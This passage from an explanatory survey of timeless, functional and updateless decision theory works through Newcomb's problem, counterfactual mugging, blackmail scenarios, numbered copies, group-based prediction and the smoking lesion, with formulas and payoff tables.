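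The predictor also doesn't have to repeat every step of Andy's thinking. In a well-known story, the young Gauss quickly found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A predictor might have a similar shortcut that provably gives the same answer as Andy's computation, and Yudkowsky would then represent both with a single node. If the shortcut is very reliable but not provably correct, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this method is somewhat ad hoc.

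An agent who follows this reasoning will become confident that it is going to one-box, and so that the box is full, but this gives it no reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. It is confident that the box is full only because it expects its decision procedure to output one-boxing. To evaluate two-boxing, it has to suppose that the procedure outputs two-boxing, and on that supposition the box is probably empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes this argument for TDT's successor, and it also works for TDT.

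### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The graph for the copy version of the prisoner's dilemma has arrows from the shared computation to both players' choices. If we set the computation's output to declining the $1,000, both players decline and the agent receives $1,000,000. If we set it to taking the $1,000, both take it and the agent receives only $1,000. The agent's probability of getting the million is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the box difference is 1. A timeless agent therefore declines, even if it wants money only for itself.

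Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, but the graph distinguishes more cases than Hofstadter's argument does. Suppose someone has bolted the opponent's lever in place, so that it declines the $1,000 no matter what. No arrow leads from the agent's computation to that choice, so the difference is 0 and a timeless agent takes the money. If the agent instead thinks there is a 5% chance that the copying failed and the opponent will choose independently, the difference is 0.95 and the agent still declines.

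### The argument for moving the surgery

Yudkowsky regards TDT as an extension of causal decision theory (CDT). Like a causal agent, a timeless agent considers what would follow from a choice rather than what the choice would reveal, so the smoking lesion problem gives it no reason to avoid smoking. The two theories differ on which node the agent should set, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons for setting the computation rather than the physical act.

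One argument for timeless decision theory is that agents should describe themselves as they describe others. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand people face an accurate predictor. Whenever he sees someone take only the opaque box, he correctly expects it to be full. But when his own turn comes, he evaluates his options on a graph in which his choice has no connection to the prediction. This can cost him money if he is careless. Suppose the box was full in 63% of past games, and Bob uses that figure as the probability that his own is full. If he could take both boxes and also bet $100, at five for one, that the opaque box is full, he would accept the bet and almost certainly lose it. To avoid this, he has to work out what he will choose before he estimates what is in the box.

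A careful causal agent infers from its own leaning towards two-boxing that the box is probably empty, and turns down the bet. It can use one graph to predict what will happen and another to evaluate its options without holding contradictory beliefs. Bob's case therefore shows that an agent using CDT must predict its own behaviour, but not that following CDT leads to the wrong choice.

Yudkowsky's argument from impossible worlds is a stronger objection to causal decision theory. When a causal agent considers one-boxing in Andy's situation, it imagines the simulation two-boxing while the real Andy one-boxes. But they run the same computation, so this cannot happen, and the agent knows it. Yudkowsky concedes that timeless agents imagine impossible worlds too. Their computation has only one possible output, so every option except the one they will choose is impossible. Unlike the causal agent,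 though, a timeless agent doesn't yet know which options those are.

This gives a principled reason to reject the causal treatment of deterministic twins, which relies on imagining that two exact copies act differently. The argument is weaker when the match is imperfect. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, a mistake is unlikely but possible, and a causal agent can consider that case without contradicting anything it knows.

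Yudkowsky also argues that if agents tested their expectations by trying the option they normally reject, only a timeless agent's expectations would prove correct. A timeless agent expects $1,000 from two-boxing, and if it two-boxes once out of curiosity, it will very probably get $1,000. A causal agent who knows that it is a two-boxer expects nothing from one-boxing, but if it tries one-boxing once, it will probably get $1,000,000. He also gives the causal theorist's reply that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the one-box button. The agent would then get nothing, as it expected. Yudkowsky accepts that observation cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about the consequences of choices that agents do not make.

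The remaining argument for timeless decision theory is that its agents end up with more money. *Ingredients* limits this claim to problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides but not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same distinction to answer the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could design a problem that rewards only agents who always choose the alphabetically first option, but success there would be no evidence of rationality. Newcomb's predictor instead pays anyone who predictably one-boxes, whatever their reasons, so we can call this a reward for irrationality only if we already assume that one-boxing is irrational.

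They treat dominance similarly. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the prediction fixed while varying the act. But if we hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the act, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. Each theory therefore has its own dominance principle, so dominance can't serve as a neutral test between them. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility they achieve, but this gives two-boxers who already reject that standard no new reason to accept it.

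### Functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. They count causal dependence as a special case, as when a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays and would have written something different if the display had been different. Coincidental similarities don't count. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

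Their formulas show how close the theory is to CDT. A causal agent and a functional agent choose the option *a* that maximises, respectively:

CDT: E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

E[V] is expected utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its set of probabilities and *G* is its graph. "Do" stands for the surgery. With a 99% accurate predictor, a functional agent calculates that the box is full with probability 0.99 if the function outputs one-boxing and 0.01 if it outputs two-boxing. The agent one-boxes because this output raises the probability of a full box by 0.98.

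Yudkowsky and Soares name the 2010 paper among several works with similar ideas. They also credit it with an initial argument that an agent can both one-box and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but they do not list what they changed. If we compare the texts, most of FDT restates TDT. FDT's function plays the role of TDT's computation, and the agent again sets the function's output wherever the function occurs. FDT's formula is more explicit than anything in the 2010 paper.

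The main change from *Ingredients* to FDT is in how the agent uses observations. In *Ingredients*, the agent first takes what it knows as given and then sets the output of its computation. FDT instead makes the observation one of the function's inputs, so an agent who sees something different sets a different node. The agent does not otherwise update its probabilities on what it sees.

The effect is clearest in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A functional agent who can see the million still considers what would happen if its function responded to full boxes by taking both. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes if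 the second were empty. Then the expected payoff is $990,010 if its function responds to full boxes by leaving the $1,000, and $11,000 if it responds by taking both. The agent therefore leaves $1,000 that it can see and could safely take, and Schwarz objects to this behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy, although this makes no difference to the problems in their paper. Both features bring FDT close to updateless decision theory, whose best-known application is counterfactual mugging, a problem about whether to pay after losing a coin toss.

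Neither TDT nor FDT includes a method for drawing the graph. *Ingredients* acknowledges gaps where computations depend on one another, are correlated to an uncertain degree, or reason about one another without running an exact simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and call the lack of a method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. CDT needs a graph too, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable account for the other kinds of dependence. Such an account is difficult to give because supposing that a function has a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what would follow from one. With an exact copy or an exact simulation, we can still draw the arrows because we know the same computation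 runs in both places.

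## Updateless decision theory chooses one policy for all copies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) proposed an agent that works without the graph a timeless agent needs. Yudkowsky had not yet published timeless decision theory (TDT), and Dai did not expect him to do so soon, so he combined ideas from the forum LessWrong with his own into what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent has a description of each world it cares about. It finds the places in those descriptions that depend on its own decision procedure, and chooses the output that makes the worlds go best. Its observations do not change the weight it gives to each world.

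### The formula

Dai starts from the perspective of a decision algorithm with source code *S*. The algorithm receives an input *X*, a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*.

If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, any program that runs *S* on *X* as one of its steps will continue with *Y*, and we can trace what it does next. The choice of *Y* also has consequences for programs that do not contain *S* but contain something logically related to it, such as a differently written procedure that always gives the same output as *S*, or one that agrees with *S* on only some inputs.

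Dai applies this to the physical world by treating a universe as a program that runs *S* as one of its parts. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so it has a list of candidates, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. An execution history is a complete record of what happens when one of these programs runs. *E* is a combination of histories, with *E*₁ for *P*₁, *E*₂ for *P*₂ and so on. The utility function *U* gives a value to each combination.

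McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the rule formally. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of returning *Y* on input *X* is:

EU(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum is over every combination of histories the agent considers possible. *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. Dai writes this probability as *P*_Y(*E*) and assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies it. The agent calculates the sum for each possible output and returns the one with the highest total.

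*M* covers the agent's uncertainty about what the programs will do. Its uncertainty about which program describes the real universe goes into *U*. If the agent values what happens in each program independently of the others, *U* is a weighted sum:

*U*(*E*) = *w*₁ × *u*₁(*E*₁) + *w*₂ × *u*₂(*E*₂) + …

Here *u*₁(*E*₁) is the value of history *E*₁, and *w*₁ is the weight that serves as the prior probability of program *P*₁. The weights are part of the algorithm from the start, and observations don't change them.

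UDT also differs from TDT in how it interprets "if the algorithm returned *Y*". According to the LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT treats consequences as evidential decision theory does, whereas a timeless agent performs surgery on a graph. This disagreement continued after 2009. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory partly because it emphasized causal graphs.

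### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates can still use evidence. In the forum thread *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), one participant objected that a blackjack player needs to respond to the cards actually dealt and has no use for thinking about the cards drawn in other universes. Another replied that a UDT agent uses evidence to work out where its decision has effects. If nothing in a world depends on what *S* returns for input *X*, that world adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and the agent doesn't need to set that world's weight to zero.

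Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so accurate probabilities score best on average. The agent gives every possible order of draws the same weight.

The agent receives the input "red" only in orders that begin with a red ball, so its output for that input affects only the scores in those orders. The second ball is also red in four ninths of them, so the best output is 4/9. An agent that updated its probabilities in the usual way would give the same answer.

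The two methods can disagree when an event in one world depends on what the agent would do after an observation it makes only in another world. This rarely happens with urns or cards, but a predictor can easily cause it.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulation

In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, we can describe the world with a single program of four steps:

1. Run *S* on input *X*. This is the simulation.
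2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the output was one-boxing, and otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run *S* on input *X* again. This is the agent's actual choice.
4. Pay out the contents of the chosen box or boxes.

The simulation has the same memories and observations as the agent, so *X* is the same in steps 1 and 3. If *S* is deterministic, its output is the same too. One-boxing therefore leads to a history worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing to one worth $1,000. The box difference is 1, as it is for TDT, and the agent takes only the opaque box.

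Nothing in *X* reveals whether the agent is the simulation in step 1 or the person in step 3. A UDT agent doesn't need to know how likely each possibility is, because it chooses a single output that will occur in both places, and *U* gives a value to the whole history. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts this as "You're all your copies at once." The formula has no term for the probability of being the simulation, and the answer would be the same if the predictor ran the simulation a thousand times.

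In the MIRI/OP exchange, the decision theorist Abram Demski makes a similar distinction. An agent that identifies with one instance of itself has to average over the instances it might be, while an agent that identifies with all its instances avoids this problem by evaluating an action for all of them together.

The formula avoids the question partly because *U* depends on what happens in each world, so it cannot express a wish for money to go to "me, whichever copy I am". This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where only one payment takes place, or in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy with the same input, where both players always receive the same amount. In that dilemma the agent declines the $1,000, as a timeless agent does. But if one copy could gain only at the other's expense, the agent's choice would depend on how much weight *U* gave to each copy's money.

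### Two numbered copies

In 2010 Dai found a flaw in his formula. Suppose someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without communicating. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

The copies now have different inputs, so a single output no longer covers both. Copy 1 chooses what *S* returns for the input "1" and needs to know what this implies about the output for "2". If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10.

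Either way, A and B are equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they receive nothing. Treating the two choices as independent doesn't help. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 is equally likely to choose either option, A and B are each worth $5, and the copies again have no reason to choose differently from each other.

The original formula, now called UDT 1, can succeed here if a programmer gives the agent a mathematical intuition that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, whatever the other one does. Copy 1 would then expect $10 from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 would expect the reverse, so copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B. But the programmer would have to solve the coordination problem in advance, because nothing in the formula leads the agent to those beliefs.

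Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, has the agent set its input aside and compare whole policies. There are four:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies run the same code on the same list and so select the same policy. If they select the third policy, each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

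In McAllister's definition, the expected utility of a policy *f* is:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

*M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the algorithm followed policy *f*. The input *X* does not appear in this formula. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers the best policy never has to calculate expected utility again, since it can look up the right output for any input.

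The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs. With two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs, there are 2²⁰ policies, or 1,048,576. Each input contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, so the number of possible inputs is enormous and no real agent could search every policy. UDT 1.1 therefore defines the best choice but doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

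The solution also relies on the copies having the same source code and preferences. Two agents with different code might break the tie differently and end up with nothing. Dai suspected that the logical relations between agents' choices might not be enough alone to derive good and fair outcomes for agents with different code and preferences, since they were not enough even for an agent and its copy.

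He also suspected that TDT had the same flaw, though he did not understand that theory well enough to be sure. One reason to suspect this is that a computation in Yudkowsky's sense includes its inputs, so the numbered copies run different computations, and setting the output of one does not automatically set the output of the other.

### Counterfactual mugging

UDT and TDT clearly disagree on counterfactual mugging, a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving it by not updating. Omega, a completely honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

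| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on tails** | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse on tails** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a useful reputation. It didn't know about the game before the toss, so it could not have signed a contract penalising it for refusing. Some physicists believe that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe, so the agent might pay to benefit another version of itself. To exclude this reason, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all branches.

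A UDT agent gives the heads and tails worlds a weight of one half each, even after it learns that the coin landed tails. It compares the outputs it could return when Omega asks for money. Returning "pay" costs $100 in the tails world and brings $10,000 in the heads world, because Omega's prediction there depends on the same output. The expected gain is $4,950, so the agent pays. UDT 1 and UDT 1.1 agree because only one input calls for a decision.

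Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let *d* be the amount by which a policy of paying on tails raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. The expected gain from paying is then ½ × *d* × $10,000 − ½ × $100, so even an agent that doubts whether Omega can predict it at all should pay if *d* is greater than 0.01.

### Why a timeless agent refuses

A timeless agent updates on what it knows before it chooses the output of its computation. After it has seen the coin land tails, it gives the heads world a probability of zero. Even if it agrees that Omega would have predicted its choice correctly in that world, the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

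A TDT agent still refuses when it knows that Omega makes its prediction by running an exact copy of it, so the refusal does not come from vagueness about which computations count as the agent's own. That vagueness may explain why TDT gives no clear verdict in other cases, but here TDT clearly disagrees with UDT.

An updating agent's refusal to pay also doesn't depend on whether it chooses single outputs or whole policies. In the MIRI/OP exchange, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates an agent that evaluates policies but still updates from one that does not update at all, and Demski replied with counterfactual mugging. An updating agent can consider the policy "pay on tails", but once it knows the coin landed tails, it values that policy at −$100. The numbered copies present a different difficulty, because both exist in the same world and an agent that learns it is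 number 1 therefore can't rule out any world.

| Agent | Compares | Weights | Numbered copies | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1 | Outputs for its present input | Prior | Can fail | Pays |
| UDT 1.1 | Whole policies | Prior | Succeeds | Pays |
| A policy chooser that updates | Whole policies | Revised after each observation | Succeeds | Refuses |

TDT's place in this comparison is unclear. Demski thinks TDT already included the idea of controlling one's policy, whereas Dai suspected it would fail with the numbered copies. On either view, a TDT agent updates and therefore refuses to pay Omega.

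A timeless agent that knew about the game before the toss would want to become an agent that pays, since this is worth $4,950 to it. It would sign a contract or rewrite its own code to do so if it could, just as a causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would pay for a pill that makes it one-box. One of Yudkowsky's arguments for TDT is that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. By the same reasoning, counterfactual mugging favours UDT over TDT, and soon after Dai's proposal Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have to accept UDT because of this argument.

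The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this kind of conflict between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency. Someone who sets an alarm at night and repeatedly snoozes it in the morning is an everyday example. UDT removes the conflict by having the agent use the same weights before and after the toss. This does not show that the earlier preference was the rational one, since an agent that refused both before and after the toss would also be consistent.

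### The objection that paying is a known loss

The obvious objection is that the coin has already landed, so the agent knows it is giving away $100 and will never receive the $10,000. Nesov raises this objection himself and ends by asking whether paying for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

This objection is harder for defenders of UDT to answer than the corresponding one in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 but almost always leaves with a million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer than one that refuses, and knows this when it pays. Defenders can reply that paying has a higher average payoff over both outcomes of the toss, but an agent that has seen tails will ask why it should still care about that average.

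One reply in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* is to imagine that the coin had landed heads, and Omega said that it would have given you $10,000 but had predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would wish you were someone who pays. Before the toss both outcomes were equally likely, so you had reason to want to be such a person, and being such a person means paying when the coin lands tails. Someone who has seen tails can accept this as a good reason to want to be a person who pays and still deny that it is a reason to pay now. Causal decision theorists say the same about people who wish they had been one-boxers before the prediction.

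Another participant offered a more ordinary case. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some participants thought you owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that repaying Bob maintains a friendship and encourages similar favours, benefits that Nesov excluded. It is also unclear whether Bob would have handed over the prize only if you were willing to repay him for a losing ticket. Without that condition, the case lacks the link between the two outcomes that makes Omega's offer worth accepting.

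In a symmetric version of the game, which removes the known loss, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses gains nothing. This argument for paying does not fully carry over to Nesov's problem, because an agent can have a reason to pay in the symmetric game even if it doesn't care about worlds it has ruled out. If it is sure it would respond to heads and tails in the same way, it can infer from its own payment that it would have paid on the other outcome, so it expects to receive the $10,000 in the actual world.

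### Blackmail and the value of ignoring a message

An agent can also save money by ignoring an observation when someone chooses what to show it by predicting how it will respond. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two such blackmail problems, both about an AI system that trades on the stock market.

In one example, a researcher has a computer virus that can cause a market crash, which would cost the system at least $150 million. The researcher would release the virus and then demand $100 million to stop it from activating. The researcher is very cautious and can predict the system's behaviour perfectly from its source code, so they will release the virus only if they are confident that the system will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million, so the researcher releases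 it. A UDT agent compares the policies as they looked before any threat. It chooses to refuse, because a policy of paying would lose $100 million, while the researcher would never threaten an agent that refuses.

The known loss reappears if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose they release the virus with probability *e* against a system that would refuse, and always release it against one that would pay. If the crash costs exactly $150 million, refusing has an expected cost of *e* × $150 million, so refusing is the better policy when *e* is less than two thirds. But when a system does face the threat, it knowingly loses $50 million more by refusing than it would by paying.

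In the other problem, the system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message either if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for the money.

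An evidential agent that updates on the message pays. It reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Calculated from the prior, the expected losses are:

Policy of paying = 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Policy of refusing = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

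A UDT agent therefore refuses. UDT resembles evidential decision theory in how it treats consequences, but keeping the prior weights leads it to a different choice here. A causal agent also refuses, because it treats the existence of a scandal as fixed. The scandal case thus gives evidential agents, but not causal agents, a reason to stop updating.

Many academic decision theorists would accept these calculations without accepting UDT. As Schwarz explains, the standard view is that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public and both of them suffer, so he would be better off paying. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. She would have less reason to target someone known to refuse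 whatever the consequences. On the standard view, a disposition to refuse can therefore be useful, but that does not make refusing rational once the threat has arrived.

### Choosing a prior

UDT's answer to counterfactual mugging depends on which prior the agent uses. If its prior gives heads a probability of *q*, paying on tails has a positive expected value when *q* × $10,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × $100, or when *q* is above about 0.0099. An agent whose prior already includes the tails result has *q* = 0 and refuses to pay, as a timeless agent does. To recommend paying, a defender of UDT must say that the agent should use the probabilities it had, or might have had, before the toss.

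The prior also has to cover other predictors the agent might have met. One participant in Nesov's discussion proposed No-mega, who never asks for money but gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is less than about 0.33.

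Defenders replied that Nesov's problem stipulates that Omega exists, and that No-mega is extremely unlikely. But an agent that does not update cannot use its meeting with Omega to dismiss No-mega, since that meeting is an observation. Its prior must already give Omega more weight. Defenders also noted that for every predictor who rewards refusal, one can imagine another who rewards payment. If the two kinds have equal weight in the prior and pay equal amounts, they cancel out and the agent should pay Omega, but UDT does not guarantee this balance.

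Demski considers the choice of a prior a basic problem for UDT. He asks how much information an agent should leave out, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent beliefs. He says he has at times thought updatelessness was doomed, in which case people who want agents to pay Omega would need another way to achieve this. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes that the same recommendations follow instead from something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. On this account, someone could pay Omega to honour an agreement they would have made before the toss, while accepting that decision theory alone gives them no reason to pay.

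## When the prediction comes from a group of similar people

When the predictor relies on how other people have chosen, the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box only to the extent that it is evidence about those people's choices. They may resemble the agent in how they reason, or only in their genes, schooling or age.

### Nine people and a majority rule

An example invented for this comparison shows how much shared reasoning matters. Ten people face Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts. Nine have already chosen, and the agent is the tenth. The predictor fills the agent's opaque box if at least five of the nine one-boxed. Of the nine, *k* run the same computation as the agent and so made the choice it is about to make. Each of the others independently one-boxed with probability 5%.

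Let *X* be the number of one-boxers among those 9 − *k* others. If the agent one-boxes, the *k* matching people did too, and the box is full when *X* is at least 5 − *k*. If the agent two-boxes, so did they, and the box is full only when *X* is at least 5. The choice makes a difference only for the values in between:

Box difference = P(5 − *k* ≤ *X* ≤ 4)

The probability that exactly *j* of *n* independent people one-box is C(*n*, *j*) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*.

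If *k* = 0, no value of *X* lies in the range and the difference is 0. If *k* = 1, exactly four of the eight others must have one-boxed:

C(8, 4) × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁴ = 70 × 0.00000625 × 0.8145 ≈ 0.00036

If *k* = 2, three or four of the seven others must have done so:

C(7, 3) × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ + C(7, 4) × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.00356 + 0.00019 ≈ 0.0038

The break-even value is 0.001, so the answer changes between one matching person and two.

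| Matching people (*k*) | Box difference | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $33 | $1,033 |
| 1 | 0.00036 | $372 | $1,015 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | $3,757 | $1,006 |
| 3 | 0.033 | $32,774 | $1,002 |
| 4 | 0.23 | $226,219 | $1,000 |
| 5 or more | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent two-boxes in every row because the nine people have already chosen. With five matching people, a causal agent that expects to two-box is sure the opaque box is empty, and it takes the $1,000.

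A timeless agent sets the output of its computation in all *k* people at once, so it two-boxes in the first two rows and one-boxes in the rest. Its choice can depend on whether one particular person counts as running its computation. If one of the nine clearly runs it and a second is a borderline case, timeless decision theory (TDT) doesn't determine a choice until the borderline case is settled. If five clearly run it, the borderline cases don't change the choice.

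An evidential agent that knows *k* gets the same figures as the timeless agent. It learns from its own choice what the matching people did, but learns nothing about the others, because the example fixes their rate at 5%. The two theories give different figures when the agent has to guess that rate.

With two matching people, one-boxing pays more on average, but more than 99% of the time a one-boxer leaves with nothing. Someone who values a million dollars only 200 times as much as a thousand should take both boxes.

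### Not knowing how many people match

An updateless agent can give each value of *k* a probability and average the results. If it thinks that one and two matching people are equally likely, the average box difference is (0.00036 + 0.00375)/2, or about 0.0021, and it one-boxes. It would one-box whenever its credence in two rather than one was above about 19%. Larger values of *k* soon dominate the average, so even a 0.5% credence that four people match is enough to make the agent one-box, whatever it thinks about the smaller numbers.

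This calculation doesn't require updateless decision theory (UDT). A timeless agent can also average over the possible values of *k* if *k* is a fact it doesn't know, just as it can average when it is unsure whether the predictor simulated it. UDT has an advantage only if there is no such fact, as when someone's reasoning is partly like the agent's. Instead of *k*, Wei Dai's formula uses a probability for what the nine would have done given each output. It can therefore include a person who matches the agent 60% of the time, but the probability has to come from outside the formula.

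How the non-matching people behave matters as much as how many people match. If the non-matching people one-boxed half the time instead of 5% of the time, a single matching person would give a box difference of 70/256, or about 0.27, because the vote would often be close. In a large group that leans heavily one way, a few matching people have almost no effect. With 99 people, a threshold of 50 and non-matching people who one-box 5% of the time, at least 41 people would have to match for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

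### Traits that bypass deliberation

A predictor that reads a gene learns nothing about how the agent deliberates. The smoking lesion is the standard problem with this structure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, set in an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent cannot observe the lesion. The amounts come from Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer worth $1,000,000.

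Almost everyone who discusses the problem thinks the agent should smoke, but a simple evidential calculation favors abstaining. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer, so abstaining appears to be worth $892,000 and smoking $109,000.

Defenders of evidential decision theory usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion works by producing a craving, and an agent that notices its craving already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no more evidence, so the agent may as well smoke.

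A functional agent doesn't need this defence. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor, which contains a model of the agent's decision, from a lesion, which does not. When a functional agent imagines its decision function giving a different output, the prediction changes but the probability of cancer stays the same. They support the distinction with an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work that a causal agent would bind itself to one-box before the prediction but would turn down an offer to bind itself not to smoke, so the two problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision. A causal theorist can agree, but only about choices made before the prediction.

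UDT's formula also permits smoking, though it does not guarantee it. We can write the world as a program that first assigns the lesion by chance, then runs the agent's algorithm on an input that includes the craving, and finally decides from the lesion alone who gets cancer. Changing the algorithm's output changes only whether the agent smokes, which is worth $1,000. The prior weights on having and lacking the lesion stay fixed, so the agent should smoke. It would abstain only if its "mathematical intuition", which estimates what follows from each output, wrongly treated an output of "smoke" as a sign of the lesion.

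In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's version of the problem, in which abstaining from gum is harmful. A gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to throat abscesses, which gum helps to prevent. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Oesterheld argues that a correlation produced by a gene differs in kind from one between similar decision algorithms, and that the latter is closer to a logical relation. He adds that even an evidential agent may have no reason to abstain. If it gives up gum because it has read the study and applied its theory, that reasoning explains the choice, so the choice is weak evidence about its genes.

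If five of the nine people behind a group forecast run the same computation as the agent, their choices are evidence much like a twin's choice. If they only grew up in the same town as the agent and went to similar schools, their choices are more like a symptom of the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

### From the lesion to an impersonal prediction

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that agents should take both boxes whenever the prediction rests on statistics about groups of people. He moves from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem in small steps, so that anyone who would smoke in the first case should find it hard to say where the reasoning changes. He treats prediction by simulation separately and reaches a different conclusion.

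Neal first removes the craving. Suppose that everyone wants to smoke to the same degree, and that everyone knows smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Smokers still get cancer more often. The only remaining explanation seems to be that the lesion affects which decision rule people use, so that those who have it tend to reason causally and smoke. The agent can't learn from a craving beforehand whether it has the lesion, so an evidential agent would apparently abstain. Neal thinks it should still smoke. He imagines noticing that people he considers rational get cancer more often than people he considers irrational, and asks whether anyone would then try to avoid cancer by choosing irrationally.

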